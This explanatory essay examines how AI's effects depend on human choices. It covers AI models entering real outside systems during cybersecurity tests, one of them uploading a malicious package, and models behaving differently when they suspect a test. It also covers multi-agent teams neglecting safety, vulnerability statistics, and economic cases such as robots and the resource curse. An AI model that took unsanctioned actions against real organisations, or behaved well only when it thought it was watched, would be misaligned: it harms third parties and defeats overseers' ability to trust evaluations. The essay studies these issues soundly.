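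Incidents during cybersecurity tests gave Anthropic strong reasons to work on this problem. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four in which Claude models entered real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs of a British government test.

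### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that ran the British test, examined a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in a test of its conduct.

Mythos 5.2 broke the rules in 3.1% of Anthropic's sandbox scenarios overall, but the rate could be much higher in scenarios it took to be real. Suppose it also suspected a test in 96% of the scenarios and never broke the rules when it did. All its violations would then fall in the other 4%, and it would have broken the rules in 78% of those. If suspicion made no difference, the rate in those scenarios would be 3.1%. The true rate is probably between these two, but the overall figure is compatible with either.

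*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's own measure. An investigator uses tools that partly reveal what is happening inside the model, and an AI judge then scores each test conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice. The share of conversations scoring 6 or more was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. These figures are lower than AISI's partly because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently.

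cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates whether this awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. That is a serious gap, and there are ways to narrow it. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ran its tests again. Bad behaviour became somewhat more common.

The sandbox results are weak evidence that test awareness doesn't fully explain the good behaviour. Opus 5.5 broke the rules about as rarely as Mythos 5.2, although test awareness affected its choices less often. If awareness were the main reason for good behaviour, we might expect Opus 5.5 to have done noticeably worse. But the two measures come from different tests, and Opus 5.5 may have suspected it was being tested in the sandbox too.

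According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared after the British incident. The two organisations have the best access to the evidence, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

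### Does greater capability make models safer?

If models became safer simply by becoming more capable, developers' choices about safety would matter less. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether more capable models were also safer. They gave each of 26 chat models of the time a single capability score, which combined its results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on various safety tests. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings were identical, 0% that they were unrelated, and −100% that they were exactly reversed.

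Some supposed safety tests measure much the same thing as capability tests. On MT-Bench, which scores how well a model's answers match human preferences, the correlation with capability was 78.7%. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, it was 62.1%. The capability tests themselves had an average correlation of 67.5%. People prefer answers from more capable assistants. A company could therefore train a larger model, score better on these tests and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

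Other safety tests gave different results. More capable models scored higher on truthfulness. Capability had little connection with scores for social bias or for resistance to users who try to talk a model out of its safeguards. More capable models did worse on a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, where knowing less counts as safer. This fits the earlier argument that better systems make fewer mistakes but are also more useful to people with harmful aims.

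The correlations don't prove that capability causes any of these changes. The companies that can afford the largest models can also afford the most post-training, which could produce a high correlation even if capability by itself didn't improve safety. Ren and colleagues also found it hard to predict which safety test scores would correlate with capability, so developers have to measure the correlation instead of assuming it.

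Recent models show similarly mixed results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, compares it with the less capable Opus 5. The newer model did better in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. When tested as an agent without Anthropic's usual extra safeguards, it helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Developers face a choice, because a model that refuses more malicious requests will often refuse more legitimate ones too.

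A model can also behave better on average and still be more dangerous. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* notes that Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview, which it restricted in April 2026, its "best-aligned model" so far, but thought it probably posed a greater alignment-related risk than any model it had released before. Anthropic compared it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more skilled than a beginner but leads climbers to more dangerous places.

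The fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox, for example, would leave the expected damage unchanged if each violation became about 13 times as harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because the incidents during testing had made Anthropic less certain.

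### Who is responsible in a team of AI agents

Even a well-trained model may behave differently when several copies work together. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the finding stated in its title. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why teams are less aligned and tried to fix the problem. The researchers ran each arrangement of agents about 30 times with each of five Claude models. The agents in a team were all copies of one model, so any difference between a team and a single agent came from how the researchers had organised the work.

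In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, sending one home cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had records of 400 invented patients, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100, 28 of whom had sepsis.

The instructions asked for a program that would catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to $1,445 even if the program treats nobody unnecessarily. A budget of $1,000 per patient covers only 14 treatments, or half of the cases. The agents therefore had to choose between saving lives and saving money. The safety score was the share of cases the program caught.

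A single agent usually favoured safety more than a team did. In the basic team, a manager divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmers each wrote one part and couldn't message one another. The table shows how many percentage points the team's safety score fell below the single agent's. In the second task, the agents wrote a program to recommend news articles, and the safety score was the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

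| Model, from least to most capable | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12–17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12–17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12–17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12–17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Greater capability did not reliably narrow the gap. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task. A company that tested only the news recommender might have concluded that its best model worked safely in teams.

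Srinivasan and colleagues then reorganised the teams. In the sepsis task, naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, raised the team's score by an average of 26 percentage points. That brought it level with a single agent, which scored 24 points above the basic team. When the manager also wrote a document setting out the whole program's safety requirements, the gain was 32 points. The document alone added 15 points. A group chat added about 12, which could be chance. Having agents review one another's code didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems.

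The explanation seems to be diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have long studied in people who see an emergency and leave it to others to help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem if they did notice. Accounting for these three behaviours removed 84% of the gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis task. This result is less conclusive than the main comparison because nobody randomly chose which teams would test their programs. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

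The safety lead was also less reliable than the average suggests. It worked unevenly with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1, and only the combination of a lead and a document was reliable across models on the sepsis task. On the news task, even this combination left Opus 4.6 about 8 points below a single agent. All five models came from one company, so other companies' models may respond differently.

Giving one agent responsibility for safety made the program in this experiment safer but more expensive, because it moved the team's decisions towards treating more patients. A hospital with little money might not welcome that. This trade-off makes the study useful for judging how much human choices matter, because real organisations also have to decide what to sacrifice for safety.

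The best arrangement also depends on the task. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied simulated groups in which each user had their own agent and the agents shared something, such as a budget or a food order. In all four settings, the group did worse than when one agent served everyone. A team leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents that shared a budget. Agents handling group food orders did better when they were stopped from placing an order until they had read their messages.

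## Field evidence from software security and biology

Experiments can isolate one choice, but they can't show what happens when many people use AI for their own purposes. Software security is a good place to look because a model that finds flaws can help both attackers and defenders. AI models became much better at finding flaws in 2026, so if capability increases both benefits and harms, both should have grown that year.

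### From a restricted model to a public one

An attacker needs to find a flaw and then develop an exploit, a method of using the flaw to do something unauthorised. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, though a working exploit also proves that a suspected flaw is real.

AI was already good at finding software flaws early in 2026. In March, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025.

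On 7 April Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, but didn't release it to the public. It gave selected organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme so they could find and fix flaws in important software first. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted the case for giving the software industry time to prepare. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) calls this approach differential access, because defenders get a capability before most attackers do.

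The restriction lasted about nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

Two days later the research organisation Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026), a review of the public evidence. The review combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model develops exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

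Epoch AI was less sure how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so some of the increase may have come from more searching rather than greater skill. Other AI tools had already searched curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in it.

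### Tests that reached real systems

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also entered another company's systems during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three.

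These incidents caused harm even though nobody involved in the tests wanted to attack a real company. They depended on both the models' capability and human decisions. A much weaker model with the same internet connection would probably have failed to get in anywhere, and a properly closed network would have stopped even the strongest model. We can't tell how common such accidents are from a handful of incidents without knowing how many tests ran safely.

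### A constant share of a doubled total

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the standard public catalogue of software flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to the use of AI to search for flaws. It had evidence that attackers were exploiting about 1.4% of the flaws, and described that share as stable.

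If attackers exploit a stable share of flaws, the number of exploited flaws grows as fast as the total. At 1.4% each year, that number rises from 674 in 2025 to 1,403 in 2026. For it to stay at 674, the share would have to fall to 0.67%.

VulnCheck's figures show that the share has fallen over a longer period. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that it was 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and 1.4% in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 exploited flaws to its list during 2025, equal to 1.8% of the flaws published that year. By mid-November 2026 it had added another 1,363, 54% more than in all of 2025, while the number of recorded flaws had doubled.

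Even that increase is uncertain. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws by the end of June, so VulnCheck must have added 868 in the next four and a half months, at more than twice the earlier rate. Attacks may have sped up sharply, or VulnCheck may have added cases it had missed. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's separate and much shorter list included 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate on that list rose 67%, so exploitation grew by both counts.

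The benefits grew too. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 security flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). Microsoft credited language models for the volume. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in July, compared with 309 a year earlier, according to The Next Web.

We can't tell whether people are safer by subtracting the number of exploited flaws from the number fixed. Attackers would never have used most of the flaws Microsoft fixed, and a single exploited flaw in a common product can harm thousands of organisations.

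### What before-and-after counts cannot prove

A rise in recorded flaws after better AI arrived doesn't prove that AI caused all of it. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that two large contributors had expanded their cataloguing and added old records, and that the world has more software. According to Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood*, the number of flaws published each month began to grow faster in October 2022, before AI was finding many of them.

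However, these older trends probably can't explain the whole surge. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) cites a mid-year forecast of about 66,000 flaws for 2026. The total passed 100,000 in mid-November, so something changed that the forecasters hadn't expected.

A doubled count of flaws doesn't mean the danger doubled either, because the flaws existed before anybody recorded them, and recording one lets people repair it. Trend Micro also found that the share of critical flaws roughly halved as the total grew.

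The counts of attacks include only those that somebody noticed. Evidence of an attack often appears months or years after the flaw becomes public, so the figures for 2026 will keep rising. The counts also don't show how many attacks would have happened without AI, or how many the extra fixes prevented.

Comparing flaws found with AI to other flaws avoids some of these problems. Garrity identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. Attackers exploit about the same share of all flaws, so the ones AI finds don't seem unusually useful to them. But this comparison doesn't show whether the attackers themselves used AI, so researchers have to investigate individual attacks to find out. Zafran's *Google Confirms AI Built a Zero-Day for Mass Exploitation* (2026) describes a case from May in which Google concluded with high confidence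 that an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for an unknown flaw. Google and the software's maker disrupted the operation before the attacker could use the exploit on a large scale.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

AI can find software flaws much faster than people can deal with the reports. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software. By 2 November, the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of these and judged 94% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the projects' maintainers, who are often volunteers.

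VulnCheck considers Glasswing's results poor. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's count from Anthropic's public ledger, which showed 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) adds that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between early September and early November, while findings grew by nearly 12,000.

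The dashboard lists 629 patched flaws, compared with the 217 marked "fixed" in the ledger. The higher figure includes every case in which a maintainer published a fix after receiving a report, even if the maintainer never replied to Anthropic (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). This broader count stood at 421 in early September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*), so maintainers patched 208 flaws between then and early November, compared with 15 on the narrower count.

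*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97 of them, or 6%. By November, maintainers had patched 12% of a much larger total, but the backlog of unpatched reports had also grown, from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

Some of that backlog doesn't need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an outside check, and some are false alarms. Of 34 published reports about curl, the maintainers rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Maintainers have to spend time on each false report before rejecting it, which delays work on the real flaws.

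The ledger also omits some of the benefit, because companies in Project Glasswing can find and fix flaws in their own products without listing them there. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports Anthropic's count for its own systems. These issues may be less serious than the open-source flaws, but the contrast with 629 patches suggests that having paid staff who control the code makes a large difference. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the models that find vulnerabilities, so both have a commercial interest in how people interpret these numbers.

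### Why patching speed matters

Publishing a patch doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it. It can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Google's researchers think this drove the rise in exploitation during 2026 more than attacks on flaws that nobody else knew about did.

In one case, a security company's AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software. Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of the public announcement, and five more groups within seven days. AI had helped defenders find the flaw, but customers who were slow to patch it were then in greater danger than before.

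Garrity found that, among flaws that attackers exploited, the median time between publication and the first evidence of attacks fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that defenders' median time to install a patch rose from 32 days to 43.

The table roughly estimates how these changes combine to affect the share of systems still unprotected when attacks begin. It assumes that a patch is available as soon as the flaw becomes public and that organisations install it at a steady rate, so a median of 43 days means half of the remaining unprotected systems get the patch every 43 days. The last column covers attackers who start within two days, as many do once somebody publishes a sample exploit.

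| Median time to install a patch | Attacks begin after 120 days | After 80 days | After 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 14% | 28% | 97% |
| 32 days | 7% | 18% | 96% |
| 14 days | 0.3% | 2% | 91% |
| 3 days | 0% | 0% | 63% |

Attackers would find 7% of systems unprotected with the older medians of 32 and 120 days, and 28% with the newer medians of 43 and 80 days. The medians come from different sets of flaws, so the exact percentages are only illustrative.

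The gap between the slowest and fastest defenders in the table widens from 14 percentage points to 28 and then 34 as attackers get faster. As the amplification claim predicts, how quickly an organisation installs patches matters more when attackers are more capable. Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model gave a similar result for defenders who search for flaws and those who don't.

Few organisations need to install 100,000 patches in three days, and none could. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends prioritising flaws by whether attackers are using them, whether attackers can reach the affected system, and how much damage they could do. Help Net Security found that the number of flaws needing urgent action had stayed about the same despite the surge in reported flaws. Better prioritisation could therefore help even an organisation that can't patch any faster.

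### Who learns of a flaw first

When attacks start within two days, even fast defenders are at risk unless they begin the repair before attackers know about the flaw. This is the argument for giving defenders early access to models like Mythos Preview. But early access helps only if the flaws get fixed, and maintainers patched few of those reported in the first six weeks of Glasswing.

Rival developers also limit how long a head start can last. On Epoch AI's trend, GPT-5.5 was only about four months behind Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic itself widened access in October, when it merged Glasswing with another programme into three levels of access (Todd, 2026, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

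People who find a flaw face a similar choice about when to publish its details. They usually tell the maintainer privately and wait a fixed time before going public. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this wait, starting in 2027, from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, says Anthropic shortened the wait because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw.

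Suppose somebody else has a 1% chance each day of finding an undisclosed software flaw. The chance that they find it within 90 days is 60%, but within 30 days it is only 26%. Publishing the details after 30 days instead of 90 protects users if the shorter deadline makes maintainers work faster. If maintainers are already overwhelmed, it gives attackers the details of flaws that still have no patch.

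### Proving that flaws are absent

Searching for flaws one at a time can leave some for attackers to find. Formal verification avoids this by proving mathematically that a program has a property, such as never reading memory it shouldn't. A computer then checks the proof. Formal verification used to be too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

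In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases it first had to repair flaws it found. One example in the announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, is a library for RISC-V computer chips. The proof shows that single-threaded test programs built with it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

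The proof in that example covers only the property somebody chose to state, so an attacker could still steal a password or exploit a part of the system outside the proof. But within those limits, a proof helps defenders far more than attackers. If many projects adopted this method, better AI could reduce the number of flaws available to both sides, instead of only helping them find flaws faster.

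### The dispute over cryptography

Some weaknesses are much harder to repair than ordinary software flaws. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. According to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, the agency wanted to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

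The two companies responded on 5 December with a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which announced no pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

There is a good case for withholding details of cryptographic weaknesses. Replacing a cryptographic method can take years, because banks, browsers and governments all have to change together. Researchers published a serious weakness in SHA-1, a widely used method, in 2005, but the main browsers did not stop trusting website certificates that relied on it until 2017. Attackers can also store encrypted messages now and read them once they learn how, and a later repair would not protect those messages.

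The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). Goldwasser reasoned that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. If a rival finds a weakness and keeps quiet, a pause leaves everybody else using a broken method without knowing it. The NSA also has mixed interests, since it both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes.

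The two sides partly disagree about how soon others will repeat the discoveries. Secrecy gives engineers time to replace the weak methods if that would take ten years, but mainly delays the warning if it would take six months. Either way, engineers need to know enough about the problem to start work on replacements.

### Why biology looks different

AI has had much less visible effect on people's ability to do dangerous work in biology. As Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out, this work takes materials, equipment and hands-on skill as well as information. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested how much AI helps with this practical work.

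From June to August 2025, a trial randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks modelled steps in producing a virus. Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models of the time did well on written biology tests, so those tests were a poor predictor of how much the models would help novices in the laboratory.

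The trial doesn't rule out that the models helped. The percentages amount to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. About 13 people in the AI group would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling in the success rate. People with AI also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, but the plausible range runs from a 26% fall to a 2.6-fold rise.

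The result is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are much more capable. They might guide a beginner through a failed experiment better, or practical skill might still be the main obstacle. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached the company's lower risk threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which concerns weapons that people already know how to make. This is the company's judgement about risk rather than a measurement of what novices can do in a laboratory. The trial also tested only beginners, and a trained biologist might lack the kind of knowledge that AI can supply.

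A modest effect would matter more in biology than in software, because defenders can't distribute a fix overnight. Even the fastest vaccines have taken months to develop, and manufacturing and distributing them takes more time. But companies that sell synthetic DNA can check who is ordering it and refuse suspicious orders.

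## The same technology under different institutions

A company chooses how fast it installs patches. Whole countries also differ in their institutions, meaning the lasting rules and organisations, such as courts, unions and tax systems, that shape what people do. Researchers can compare places that received the same technology, or the same sudden wealth, under different institutions. If the results vary with the institutions, that supports the claim that outcomes depend on human choices, although other differences between the places, such as what they sell or how they train workers, may also contribute.

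### Industrial robots in the United States and Germany

Industrial robots are reprogrammable machines that weld, paint or assemble goods without an operator. The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo studied their effect on American jobs between 1990 and 2007. They had no robot counts for each area, so they predicted the numbers from local industries. An area that began with many car factories, for example, should have received many robots. They checked whether employment and wages grew more slowly in the areas predicted to have received the most robots.

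In the United States, one extra robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.42% and the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points, according to a summary from MIT Sloan. Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace* gives the national loss as 3.3 jobs per robot. NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017) gives the loss within a single area as 5.6 jobs per robot, based on an early version of the study. Local losses are larger partly because people elsewhere gain from cheaper goods. The areas most exposed to robots had not been falling behind before 1990, so an older decline probably doesn't explain the result. In total, robots reduced employment by about 400,000 jobs, less than 0.3% of American employment in 2007.

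Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to 402 German areas in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*. Germany had many more robots per worker than the United States, so its losses should have been larger if robots had the same effect everywhere.

| | United States, 1990–2007 | Germany, 1994–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs per robot | −3.3 overall | −1.7 in manufacturing, +2.0 elsewhere |
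| Average wages | Lower | No clear change |

Most of the new German jobs were in firms that serve other businesses, such as computing, cleaning and security companies. The estimates are imprecise, and neither the loss nor the gain in the table is statistically significant by the more cautious of the two methods Dauth and colleagues use to measure uncertainty.

People who already worked in a German factory became more likely to stay there when robots arrived. Their employers moved them to new tasks that were usually better paid and less routine. Those who had to leave their factory typically earned less afterwards and did not easily recover. Young people were affected most, since they found fewer openings in manufacturing and started their careers in services instead. More of them went to university, so Dauth and colleagues think they may have gained in the long run.

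Institutions could explain why German employers kept people on. Dismissing someone is expensive in Germany, and staff can elect a works council, which the employer must consult before any dismissal. If robots make the company more productive, giving a welder a new job may cost less than firing them. In support of this, Dauth and colleagues found the manufacturing job losses mainly in areas with weaker unions. That comparison is more informative than the one between the two countries, because all the German areas had the same national laws and much the same robots.

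Exports, rather than unions, may explain the new service jobs, which came mainly from robots in car plants. Germany sells cars all over the world, so a more productive carmaker could expand and buy more from local firms, whatever its unions did. But manufacturing job losses were similar whether the robots were in car plants or elsewhere, so unions may still explain the smaller losses.

### Natural resources and the quality of government

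Oil and minerals allow a comparison across many more countries. The resource curse is economists' term for the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow slowly. Paul Krugman describes it as a "familiar though controversial proposition". Nigeria, Zambia and Venezuela fit the pattern, but Botswana, Norway and Canada don't.

Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, put the difference down to institutions. In their model, entrepreneurs choose between running productive businesses and grabbing resource income, for instance through corruption. Institutional quality is the amount of resource income that a producer gets for every dollar a grabber gets. Everyone keeps producing only if quality is at least

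resource income / (resource income + profits from production).

Quality must be at least 0.25 if resource income is a quarter of this total, and at least 0.75 if it is three-quarters. A country that coped with a small windfall may therefore be unable to cope with a larger one. Below the threshold, extra resources make the whole country poorer, because each entrepreneur who stops producing also reduces demand for other people's goods.

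Mehlum and colleagues tested the idea on 87 countries between 1965 and 1990. They measured resources by the share of raw materials and farm exports in national income in 1970. They rated institutions from 0 to 1, combining the rule of law, the quality of the bureaucracy, corruption, and the risks that a government would seize property or break contracts. They estimated that

effect of resources on yearly growth = −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality.

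The second part is called an interaction term because it lets the effect of resources depend on institutions. The table applies the formula to a country whose resource share is 10 percentage points higher.

| Institutional quality | Change in yearly growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.97 |
| 0.6 | −0.51 |
| 0.93 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.11 |

Over 25 years, the loss in the first row would leave a country more than a fifth poorer than it would otherwise be. The resource curse disappears at an institutional quality score of 0.93, which only 15 of the 87 countries reached, including the United States, Canada, Norway and Australia. Even at the top of the scale, the gain from resources is small.

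The result was more striking for minerals, which are easier to loot than farmland. The two numbers in the formula became −17.71 and 29.43, which lowers the threshold to 0.60. A mineral share 10 points higher would reduce yearly growth by 0.89 points at an institutional quality of 0.3 and raise it by 1.17 points at a quality of 1. This fits the stronger amplification claim, since the same windfall makes the worst outcomes worse and the best ones better.

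When Mehlum and colleagues left out African countries, the interaction term shrank to 11.01 and was no longer significant at the 5% level. Some of the causation may also run from growth to institutions, since growth can pay for better courts. When other researchers tried to correct for this, the effects mostly pointed in the same direction, but some were no longer significant in the smaller sample.

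### AI as a windfall

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI could affect governments the way oil wealth does. Most governments raise money by taxing what their people earn, so they have a reason to pay for schools, roads and courts. A government funded by oil has much less reason, because better schools don't bring in more oil money. If AI did nearly all the work, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI companies, and employers would no longer need to attract staff, so both would lose their main economic reason to invest in people.

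Drago and Laine think this curse would be stronger than the original. Unlike oil, AI doesn't run out, so rulers would have less reason to develop other industries. AI could also replace the soldiers and officials whom even an oil state needs. Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse was taking hold if taxes on AI and the companies that use it approached the share of government revenue that oil provides in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%). In 2022, company taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue.

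The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Oman expanded public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, a small circle around the president kept the money, and infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which led some rulers to buy support with welfare.

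Drago and Laine doubt that this would work with AI, because surveillance and armed drones could leave rulers with little to fear. They put more hope in democratic institutions like Norway's, and in keeping human work central to the economy. But Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, more than 60 years before it found oil. Such institutions make a large difference, but a government that lacks them can't simply choose to have them in time. Norway's success is therefore better evidence for the dependence claim than for the steering claim.

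It is less clear whether a windfall also damages good institutions. Nusrat Molla of Princeton's Andlinger Center says many studies suggest that it does, because governments that don't need taxes face less pressure to account for themselves. In a companion paper, *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (2006), Mehlum and colleagues warn that countries with bad institutions suffer twice if resources make those institutions worse. But their main study cites evidence of only a weak link between resource wealth and institutional quality. That is reassuring for established democracies, where people would keep their votes after losing their bargaining power at work, but less so if AI brings a much larger windfall than oil, because in their model countries need better institutions to benefit from a larger windfall.

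Oil states also sell to customers abroad, which raises the question of who would buy the output of a fully automated economy if most people had no wages. Drago and Laine answer that governments, companies and the very rich could trade land, energy and computing power among themselves. When they posted *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong, one commenter objected that AI able to automate the entire economy would already be dangerous enough to escape human control. If so, the argument about incentives could still be right, but another disaster might come first. The argument also assumes that AI will replace nearly all human work, which some people consider inevitable and others doubt.

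### Wages in early industrial Britain

Daron Acemoglu, who co-wrote the American robot study, and the economist Simon Johnson argue more broadly in their 2023 book *Power and Progress* that new technology raises wages only under two conditions. It must make workers more useful to employers rather than just replace them, and workers must have enough power to claim a share of the gains.

Their main example is Britain's Industrial Revolution, when textile machines made factory owners rich while most workers gained little for decades and worked longer hours. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% but real (inflation-adjusted) wages rose by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, by his estimates, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Acemoglu and Johnson credit the change partly to railways and other industries that created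 new kinds of work, and partly to political changes, including legal trade unions, factory laws and votes for working men.

The economic historian Gregory Clark disputes the wage data. Using different prices to calculate what wages could buy, he found that workers' living standards improved more than the pessimists believed. Allen examined Clark's figures and defended the more pessimistic view. Wage records for the period cover a limited range of jobs, and a small change in the assumed price of bread or rent can make stagnant real wages appear to rise.

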